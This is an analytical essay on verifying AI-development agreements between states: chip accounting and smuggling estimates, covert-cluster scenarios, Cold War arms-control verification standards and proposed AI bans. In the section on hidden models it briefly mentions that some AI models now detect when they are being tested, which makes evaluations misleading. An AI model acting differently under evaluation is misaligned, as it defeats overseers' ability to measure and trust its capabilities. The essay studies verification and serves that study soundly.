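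That million is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, since nobody can hide more chips than are missing. But the estimate is a judgement about what further tracing would achieve, and the figures behind it are uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten call the units chips, but Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents, so a single newer chip can count as two or more. In April 2026, Epoch AI also found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from the "other" category. Correcting this removed about a million H100-equivalents, as many as the supposed limit.

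The limit also covers only chips whose owner is unknown. A company that cooperates with its government could move its chips to a secret site and still appear in the records as their owner. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres locates only 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power, or about 3 million H100-equivalents. A determined search would find more, because the catalogue covers only large sites that Epoch AI can verify from public sources. Still, far more chips have a known owner than a known location.

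Even a very accurate count would miss large projects. Suppose inspectors could estimate the world's stock with a standard error of 1 per cent, or about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Using the plutonium test described earlier, with a 1 per cent false alarm rate, they would not have a 90 per cent chance of raising an alarm until about 730,000 H100-equivalents were missing.

Estimates for a single country have the same weakness. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of the computing available to China. Adding up shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and foreign cloud services gives about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, while estimating how much computing China's AI industry needs gives about 2.8 million. The two agree surprisingly well, given how much guesswork the second involves, but they still differ by about 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is enough for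 a serious covert project.

### What chip smuggling shows

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so smuggling offers some evidence of how many chips can go undetected. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing capacity and 3 per cent of the world's.

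Epoch AI reached this estimate in two ways. It added up public allegations of smuggling, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false claims and undetected cases to get a central estimate of 530,000. It also multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales, which gave a central estimate of 700,000.

The first result depends heavily on how much smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter does, partly because investigators detect roughly that share of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. True allegations covering 300,000 H100-equivalents would imply a total of 375,000 if 80 per cent of smuggling came to light, but 3 million if only 10 per cent did. The dealer estimates make the highest figures less likely but don't establish the total.

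Customs records provide more recent evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The September 2026 analysis finds this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Inspectors could make the same comparison under an AI agreement, although a cheating government could falsify its own figures.

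The largest prosecuted case involves employees of the American server maker Supermicro. US prosecutors accuse them of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers sent to the front company total about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Prosecutors explicitly place only $510 million worth in China in the indictment, but those servers moved in just two months, April and May 2025. At the same ratio of value to computing power, they would amount to about 29,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times the number at which satellites can reliably find a site.

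Another large case has not been proved. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and late 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would have about as much computing capacity as 111,000 H100s. They may not have gone to China, and Epoch AI allows for that in its estimate. Supermicro and Megaspeed together account for almost 90 per cent of the computing capacity in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions.

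Smaller cases show that a visit from inspectors is not always enough. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order for 2,400 chips. The order was so large that Nvidia had to check the installation in person, yet Epoch AI still counts the chips as diverted. CNAS (2025), an American research organisation, reports that police in Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million.

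It is hard to say how long these schemes ran before anyone noticed. In the Supermicro case, American officials stopped shipments to the front company long before the charges became public, so the indictment date makes detection look slower than it was. Megaspeed had been importing chips for about two years before journalists reported the discrepancy. Investigators who catch a smuggler can often trace earlier shipments, but finding them late may be of little use to a leader with a year or less to respond.

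The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents show that large numbers of chips can escape a control system run by one country, but not that anyone could assemble a secret cluster of that size. Chinese dealers often sold the chips in batches of a few hundred, and because the sales were legal in China, buyers had little reason to hide the chips from their own government. A joint system would have better records and more inspectors, but it might also face a government that was helping the smugglers.

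### Plan A and the covert project

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China regulate AI together. The two countries control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that both countries can inspect. They make AI research public and raise the permitted level of AI capability at the same pace. This resembles technology sharing, because the leading country gives up its secrets. But China keeps developing AI, and the agreement is meant to leave the two countries roughly level.

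The planners expect to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author also wrote part of the plan. The largest data centres would be hard to hide, and customer records would reveal most of the other chips. That target is much higher than the 78 per cent Epoch AI could trace to an owner, but governments could demand records that companies don't publish. It is still ambitious, because smugglers may already have diverted 3 per cent of the world's stock to China.

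By the scenario's estimate, a skilful diversion starting a year before the agreement could give China between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing without producing unambiguous evidence. In one branch, China's covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. Roughly half of the world's total goes to AI research and development, so the lawful projects have about 200 times as much computing for research as the covert one.

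The planners conclude that such a project would probably fail, because computing power is one of the main drivers of AI progress. To keep new algorithms from reaching the covert project, the scenario also has AI advance mainly through larger data centres, which a covert project can't copy. Astral Codex Ten reports that the project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. During that time, better lie detectors and privacy-preserving checks would make it harder to hide. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that it would both stay hidden and advance fast enough at less than 10 per cent, and concludes that China would have no reason to try.

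That conclusion depends on what happens when a covert project fails. If every failure ended the agreement, cheating would make sense only if victory were worth more than nine times what China would lose. But if a project made slow progress without being discovered, China would lose little beyond what it spent on chips and staff. Even a 5 per cent chance of a decisive victory might then look attractive.

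The large lawful stock of chips also protects the agreement, because it makes a covert project small by comparison. A strict limit on computing slows everyone down, but it also makes each hidden chip more dangerous. If the two countries had cut the computing used for research to 1 million H100-equivalents, a covert project of 500,000 would have half as much as all the lawful projects together.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China would benefit from the agreement even if its covert project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States. That is a reason for China to sign, but it doesn't by itself make cheating worthwhile, since China would get the same benefit by complying.

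Other critics doubt that good monitoring would be enough. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes at length how governments would see each other's computing but not how they would make decisions together. This matters for detection because someone would have to decide whether 500,000 missing H100-equivalents were an accounting error or a covert project.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan avoids the hardest bargain. It gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which the United States would probably refuse. If the United States kept a decisive lead instead, China would see the agreement as a way of holding it back. Any technology-sharing agreement faces this difficulty, because the country that is behind has to accept second place.

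### Progress that needs few chips

Counting chips reveals little about algorithms, which can make the same chips far more useful. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 from the American company Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers developed about half of these innovations with less than eight H100-equivalents of computing capacity. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

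Researchers at AI companies report that many ideas work at a small scale but fail at a large one, and the benefits of some of the most important innovations vary with scale. A covert team would therefore need a larger cluster to find out which of its ideas were useful, which would make the team easier to detect. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much a shortage of computing slows research, so it is hard to say how far a team could get with a few hundred chips.

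A team might also develop a method on hidden chips and then use it to train a model on a large, lawful cluster. Scher proposes that inspectors review the training code on all monitored clusters, mostly with automated tools, to look for new methods. This would prevent a small covert project from using a lawful cluster to make up for its lack of computing power, but it would not help against a cheater with a large hidden site.

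Competition between American and Chinese companies already shows that chip counts can be a misleading measure of AI progress. Anthropic describes the computing lead of the United States and other democracies as substantial, but says Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in model intelligence. Anthropic uses this comparison to argue for protecting the lead, so it has an interest in presenting the race as close. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan also describes Chinese companies turning to better algorithms and engineering because they have fewer chips. A leader that judged a laggard's progress by its data centres alone would therefore underestimate that progress.

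Methods also spread through publications, departing employees and theft. One critic of Plan A warns that if researchers can publish freely, someone may discover and publish an algorithm that produces superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wants governments to restrict what researchers may share. The plan's defenders reply that it already tries to slow dangerous algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant points out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could use it without the other finding out.

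Technology sharing can make a covert project easier to hide, because the leader deliberately hands over knowledge that can reduce the computing such a project needs. Suppose a covert project needs 100,000 H100-equivalents to succeed, and the leader then shares a technique that halves the computing required. A project of 50,000, which is easier to hide, would now be enough. Unless inspectors get better with every such transfer, the agreement gradually becomes less safe for the leader. The leader could reduce this danger by sharing finished applications, such as tools for medicine or weather forecasting, instead of techniques for training models.

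### What the leader can hold back

A laggard checking on the leader has a different problem, because it can't see models the leader has trained but not released.

The commercial cost of hiding a discovery, which reassured Stafford and Trager in 2022, may matter less now. Scher notes that the leading companies are trying to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers. An unreleased model that does such work can still be valuable to the leader and may help it make further discoveries, which it can also withhold.

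Hidden models also distort the laggard's estimate of how far behind it is. If its best model matches the one the leader released six months ago, it may conclude that the gap is six months. But if the leader keeps each new model secret for four months before release, the real gap is ten months. An error of that size could prevent an agreement.

Testing the leader's models would help only if the laggard could access them. Scher discusses using outside tests to spot unexplained gains in capability, but such tests can't reach a model that a company keeps entirely secret. Access before release would shorten the delay, though the leader would still decide when a model was ready for testing.

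Test results can also mislead, because some models now detect when they are being tested. Scher's examples include Anthropic's April 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers also can't accurately predict a model's capabilities from the computing, data and methods used to build it. A surprisingly good result may therefore justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the leader has hidden a discovery.

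The laggard could instead compare what the leader discloses with how much computing it uses. Suppose monitoring shows that the leader's laboratories performed 10^28 operations for research in a year, while the models and experiments they disclosed account for 6 × 10^27. The missing 40 per cent might have gone to failed experiments or to a secret model. The laggard would know how much computing the leader had to explain. If both sides trusted an automated system to inspect the records, the leader could explain it without publishing its code. But the comparison would not reveal a discovery that took only eight chips, because the computing involved would be too small to notice.

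Scher describes several measures for catching forbidden research that a laggard could adapt to find withheld discoveries:

- **Records.** Laboratories could keep a cryptographically signed record of their code, which inspectors could later compare with their products. A signed record is hard to alter afterwards, but it contains only what the laboratory enters.
- **Signed statements.** Five or more employees from different divisions could regularly certify that the laboratory had withheld nothing. This is cheap, and someone who refused to sign would alert the inspectors, but Scher expects such statements to be ineffective against a highly competent cheater.
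- **Resident auditors.** Inspectors could work full-time inside a laboratory, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. They would see much more than visitors, including discoveries that the leader was not yet obliged to share.

Resident auditors would be the most informative and the hardest for the leader to accept. Employing them through an international body might help if both sides trusted it to keep secrets from the laggard. The leader could also promise less, such as sharing only models that were at least a year old. The auditors would then not need to see its newest work, and the laggard could compare each model it received with what the leader had been selling a year earlier. That comparison would still not cover models the leader had used only inside its own laboratories.

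## How much risk of cheating governments accept

Even an inspector who works full-time inside a laboratory will miss some things. A government that joins a technology-sharing agreement therefore has to decide how much undetected cheating it will accept. It may require a much higher probability of detection than would be needed to deter its rival.

*Verification*, which the physicist Allan Krass wrote for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in 1985, uses a ban on underground nuclear tests to illustrate how deterring a cheater can require a lower chance of detection than reassuring the other side. A 30 per cent chance that seismographs will identify a secret test might deter a country from holding one, but its treaty partner might still insist on 90 per cent.

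### Deterrence and reassurance

A 30 per cent chance of detection can be enough to make cheating a bad bet but still be too low for the monitoring government. Suppose the government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival will cheat anyway. The chance of undetected cheating is then 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 per cent. If the government will accept only 2 per cent, it needs a 90 per cent chance of detection.

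How much a government will accept depends on what it stands to lose. Measure every outcome against an open race, and let an agreement that both sides keep be worth 1. If inspectors find cheating in time, both sides return to the race, which is worth 0. If they miss it, the government loses *L*. When the rival cheats with probability *p* and inspectors detect cheating with probability *q*, joining is worthwhile if

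1 − *p* ≥ *p*(1 − *q*)*L*.

The table shows the lowest detection probability at which a government would join.

| Loss from undetected cheating (*L*) | Rival cheats with probability 5% | Rival cheats with probability 20% | Rival cheats with probability 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| 10 | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| 40 | 53% | 90% | 98% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% | 99% |

The deterrence threshold could be 30 per cent throughout the table, because it depends on what the rival would gain and lose. At the monitoring costs Gan assumes, a government in the bottom right would have to do without an agreement, because even 95 per cent detection is far too expensive.

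Krass distrusted calculations of this kind and called game theory "hopelessly inadequate" for real verification problems. Nobody can measure *L*, and *p* is a guess about another government's character. But the table shows how much the required detection rate depends on that guess. With a loss of 10, a government that trusts its rival needs no inspectors, while one that thinks cheating is as likely as not needs 90 per cent detection, even if both have read the same intelligence reports.

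### What "adequate" meant

American officials had to turn such judgements into a public standard when they asked the Senate to approve arms control treaties. The Carter administration's standard was "adequate" verification, which it used to defend SALT II, the 1979 treaty with the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons.

Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, argued that the Soviet Union could hide only violations too small to make a military difference, and that larger ones would be detected in time for a response. Adequate verification therefore meant the ability to detect large-scale cheating.

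One senator said that the word "adequately" bothered him. Brown answered that whether that standard was good enough depended on the alternative. For arms control, the alternative was an unlimited arms race. In the table, the value of joining likewise depends on how bad a race would be.

Negotiators also reduced the risk of undetected cheating by choosing limits that were easier to verify. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that the first SALT agreement limited missile launchers instead of missiles or warheads partly because of what each side could monitor. Satellites could count launchers. *The Verification Issue*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, explains that counting warheads would have required inspectors on the ground, which Moscow refused. An AI agreement could similarly limit large data centres instead of banning certain research, but research that needed few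 chips would then remain legal.

Officials also accepted weak verification when they saw little use in the weapon. In 1976, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency acknowledged that the ban on biological weapons was hard to verify, but still judged it to be in the American interest. The agency reasoned that such weapons were of doubtful value and would not much affect the nuclear balance, which in the table's terms means a small *L*.

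The Soviet government evidently valued these weapons more highly, since it was expanding its secret programme at the time. A government can learn little about the other side's temptation to cheat from a low estimate of its own loss. By 1984, after reports of violations, Vice-President George Bush was complaining that the ban had no effective verification or enforcement.

### From SALT to the INF Treaty

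President Reagan replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. The Heritage Foundation describes this as a stricter test that put more weight on inspections inside the other country. Like his predecessors, Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first arms control director, wanted to detect real threats in time, but he also wanted to make ambiguous situations less likely.

The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations had reported excellent Soviet compliance with the SALT agreements. Krass writes that the Reagan administration rejected the agreements "on the basis of the same evidence".

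The Soviet habit of encrypting radio signals from missile tests shows how this could happen. An official who wanted adequate verification would ask whether the encryption could hide anything large enough to affect the military balance, while one who read the treaty as a contract would ask whether it broke the terms, however little it concealed. Some critics went further and wanted proof that no violation existed. They liked to say, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." Krass points out that this is true by definition, so no inspection could answer it.

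The evidence had changed somewhat. The United States lost its listening posts in Iran during the 1979 revolution, which made Soviet missile tests harder to follow. In 1976, a panel known as Team B had challenged the CIA's estimates of Soviet forces, and the agency's later assessments were gloomier. But the change of administration mattered a great deal. Reagan appointed several people who had long taken a harder line on verification and were less willing to excuse an unclear signal.

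Reagan's own officials made an argument close to Brown's when they defended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres and let each side inspect the other's missile sites at short notice.

Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, told the Senate that no system could guarantee that the Soviet Union had not hidden some missiles. According to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, he argued that keeping a militarily significant force in secret would be costly and risky. Its missiles would also become less reliable, because the Soviet Union could not flight-test them without exposing them.

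A speech in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* likewise defines effective verification as the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. William Colby, a former CIA director, conceded that the Soviet Union could hide one weapon or several but said it could not hide "an effective military force", the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. Critics of the treaty saw many more opportunities to cheat. Some supporters also doubted that anyone could ever verify full compliance but still wanted the treaty. The Senate approved it in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5.

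"Effective" verification had therefore come to mean roughly what "adequate" verification had meant, but with inspectors. The INF Treaty was also easier to verify than SALT II because it banned a whole class of missiles, so finding even one would prove a violation.

### Why the Cold War standard may be too loose for AI

Nitze's reassurance depended partly on hidden missiles getting worse with time, but a hidden AI project may get better. Its staff can test new models without leaving the building, and each improvement in algorithms lets the same chips do more. Chips wear out, but a project that needs only a year will not have to wait for replacements.

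The superpowers could also withstand an undetected violation because they already had so many weapons. Stafford and Trager give the example of two rivals with a hundred warships each, for whom one more ship makes much less difference than it would if they had one each. They think a race for transformative AI is more like the race for the first atomic bomb, in which an almost finished weapon is worth little compared with a finished one.

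Krass describes a proposal to end the production of nuclear explosives that shows how much cheating the older reasoning could allow. It would have accepted a monitoring system that could miss secret annual production equal to 1 per cent of the American stockpile, about 1 tonne of plutonium or 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. That margin seemed safe between countries that could already destroy each other.

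Krass says this would be enough for at least 1,000 weapons a year, which looks too high. At the IAEA's figure of 8 kg per weapon, a tonne of plutonium a year is enough for 125 weapons, or 1,250 over the ten years the proposal covered. Either way, Brown thought no president could defend such a figure in public. An accusation that the president was allowing the Soviet Union that many illegal bombs would be on the front page of the *New York Times*.

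The proposal could at least compare a missed violation with an existing stockpile. If one successful covert project could produce transformative AI, there would be no stockpile for comparison, and the smallest significant violation might also be decisive.

### Whose tolerance counts

An American treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so the government may accept less risk of cheating than the president or even most senators would. Suppose the highest chance of undetected cheating each senator would accept varies evenly across the Senate from 0 to 60 per cent. Half the Senate would then vote for a treaty with a 30 per cent risk, but the risk would have to be 20 per cent or less to win two-thirds.

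Negotiators know whose votes they need, and Krass reports that the American team constantly had Senator Henry Jackson's concerns in mind during the SALT talks. Jackson and two other influential senators later stressed that losing the Iranian posts would make important parts of SALT II impossible to verify. The Congressional Research Service concluded from the debate that adequate verification was crucial to winning congressional approval.

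In Moscow, only a few people near the top needed reassurance, and they had far more published information about American forces than Washington had about Soviet forces. Many West Europeans saw verification as mainly an American concern. Two governments facing the same chance of undetected cheating could therefore react very differently, even if they would lose equally from it.

A president can avoid the two-thirds rule by asking both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by simple majority. Carter considered this for SALT II but feared it would look like an attempt to evade the Senate. An AI agreement could be approved this way despite a higher risk of cheating, but it would also start with more opponents who might later try to end it.

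Politicians may also raise doubts about verification when they oppose an agreement for other reasons. A senator who wants the United States to keep racing may find it easier to say that the other side will cheat than to say so openly, and better inspections would not win that senator's vote.

Most legislators and voters can't judge the evidence themselves. When President Kennedy saw the first photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba in 1962, his experts' conviction persuaded him more than the pictures did, according to his adviser McGeorge Bundy. Records of what ran on an AI chip would be even harder for an outsider to interpret. In 1979, Representative Les Aspin proposed that Congress play a larger role in verification, so that members of the opposition party could confirm that the administration was not manipulating the results. Congress did not pass his bill, but governments could apply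 the same idea to an AI agreement that has to survive several elections.

### Staying in after a violation

A government also shows its tolerance by how it responds to detected cheating. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records that American officials raised concerns about a new Russian cruise missile in meetings from 2013, and Russia repeatedly denied any violation. In October 2016, the United States called a meeting of the treaty's commission for resolving such disputes. In late 2017, the United States published the missile's Russian name, 9M729. By then, Russia had moved from testing to deployment, and the United States later reported that several battalions had the missile.

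The United States left the treaty in August 2019, about six years after it first raised the violation. A strict trigger strategy would have ended the agreement much sooner. American leaders may have been willing to tolerate the violation, or they may have hoped to persuade Russia to comply and feared that leaving would divide the NATO allies. They could accept the delay because Russia already had other nuclear missiles that could reach the same targets, so the new one did not suddenly change the strategic position.

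The same patience could ruin an AI agreement, because the response window in Gan's model is at most a year. A leader that spent six years meeting and protesting would also keep sharing technology with the laggard, unless it had arranged to suspend transfers during a dispute.

### Countries with a protector

Stafford and Trager write that minor powers under a major power's nuclear umbrella (its promise to defend them with nuclear weapons if necessary) will take risks that the major power would not take in giving up technology. They offer no data, but the reasoning is plausible.

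A protector reduces what its ally would lose if a neighbour cheated. Suppose a country would lose 40 without a protector, as in the earlier table, and 10 with a reliable one. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the neighbour cheats, the protector lowers the detection probability the country needs from 90 to 60 per cent. If the country thinks there is an even chance that the protector will keep its word, its expected loss from cheating is 25 and it needs a detection probability of 84 per cent. A protector's promise can therefore partly replace inspectors, but it loses value as soon as the ally begins to doubt it.

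Some of the history fits, because South Korea and Taiwan both wanted nuclear weapons more when they had less trust in American protection. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from the country. The United States then put heavy pressure on South Korea to stop, and it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975. Taiwan also worked towards a weapon while it depended on American protection, and American pressure ended its programme as well.

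The same cases support a different explanation. An ally that depends on a major power for its defence is easy for that power to threaten, so it may give up a weapon because its protector insists. Its decision would then tell us little about how much cheating by its neighbours it would tolerate. Protectors may also prefer allies that had no great wish for a bomb. Other countries without nuclear weapons lack the money or expertise to build them. Britain and France built and kept their own nuclear weapons although they belonged to NATO, so an alliance with the United States was not always enough to stop a country from arming itself.

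The argument is of little help with the hardest AI agreement, one between the United States and China, because neither country has a protector that would make up for its losses if the other cheated. It could matter more for countries such as Japan or South Korea, which might agree to stay out of a race for transformative AI if an ally that was ahead promised to defend them against the effects. They would then have to trust that ally to keep its promise after it had become far more powerful than them.

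### Selling chips with conditions

American chip exports show what risks a government takes when it expects to profit. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Each chip is equivalent to two or more H100s, so the limit for each company is at least 70,000 H100-equivalents. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. In May, the United Arab Emirates had promised to bring its security rules closer to American rules and to prevent diversion of American technology.

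The terms for China were tighter. In January 2026, the department began reviewing sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, case by case. The volume could not exceed half of what American customers bought, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and buyers had to show adequate security procedures. Trump had said the sales would protect national security, create American jobs and keep the country's lead in AI. The department's new limits of November 2026 show that this judgement can change within a year.

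In these deals, buyers accept safeguards in exchange for access. None of them agreed to stop any research, so the sales show how much diversion Washington would risk, but not whether it would trust a rival to give up transformative AI.

Even a small rate of diversion matters when sales are this large. If 5 per cent of one Gulf company's chips went missing, someone could assemble a cluster of 3,500 H100-equivalents, well below the 10,000 at which satellite imagery can reliably reveal a site. The seller would depend on the buyer's reports and on inspectors' chip counts to detect the loss.

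A count would also miss customers who use the chips remotely, because every chip could be where the records placed it while a Chinese laboratory used the whole data centre. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. American law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted by 369 to 22 to close this gap, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

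The US government tolerated a well-known weakness for years, perhaps because fixing it would have reduced American companies' sales. Anthropic wants stricter controls on China but also wants the United States to export more AI to other countries, arguing that countries that build on American systems will give China fewer footholds. A government that shares this view has a reason to accept some leakage from its partners, since refusing to sell to them might send them to a Chinese supplier.

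### The leak in a proposed ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, has drafted an agreement that would tolerate much less risk of cheating. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. Countries could keep using today's systems. The coalition could also attract reluctant members by giving them access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, so the plan resembles a technology-sharing agreement.

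The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It also restricts research that would make AI more capable. Anyone who owns more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

The draft accepts the risk from smaller clusters. At the speed assumed earlier for hidden sites, 16 H100-equivalents would reach 10^22 operations in 18 days but would need almost five years to reach 10^24. One such cluster is therefore a minor danger. But a government could secretly coordinate a thousand of them, each of which would look legal to a visiting inspector. Together they could in principle reach 10^24 operations in about two days, though slow connections between the sites would delay this.

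Better algorithms would let cheaters do more with the same chips. If the computing needed for a given result kept falling by two-thirds a year, a single H100 would do more in three years than 16 do today. Scher and colleagues give this as their main reason for restricting research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. Sudden advances would be worse. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven, as much as almost two years of ordinary progress.

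MIRI's team also rejects the idea that hidden chips are harmless if lawful projects have many more. They write that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies on the opposite view, since its lawful projects are meant to stay far ahead of any covert one. The two groups disagree because they fear different outcomes. If the danger is that a rival will win, the risk depends on how far behind the covert project is, but if any superhuman AI could kill everyone, a covert project is dangerous as soon as it can build one, whoever else is ahead.

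These fears also lead governments to accept different risks of cheating. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. For a government that fears extinction above all, a successful covert project is about as bad as an open race. Undetected cheating is then little worse than having no agreement, so even a poorly monitored ban is worth joining. A government that mainly fears defeat would lose far more from undetected cheating and should demand much better detection.

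But being better than a race is a low standard for people who call a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. MIRI's agreement might have to last for decades, so small annual risks would add up. If a covert project had a 0.5 per cent chance of succeeding each year, the chance of one succeeding within 30 years would be about 14 per cent. Keeping the total below 1 per cent would require an annual risk of no more than about one in 3,000.

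The case for accepting no leak is that a country with working chips could break the agreement openly and finish before others could stop it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the existing chips and the factories that make them might force a cheater to spend a decade or more rebuilding, which would give other countries far more time to intervene. They still prefer to keep the chips, because people would otherwise lose the AI services they already use and governments would be less likely to sign. They are optimistic that strong monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

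That optimism is hard to test before an agreement exists. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project will succeed against the risk of ending the agreement and building the technology themselves. A government in that position would need an estimate of how many chips were missing and what they could do, and its rivals would have strong reason to dispute it.
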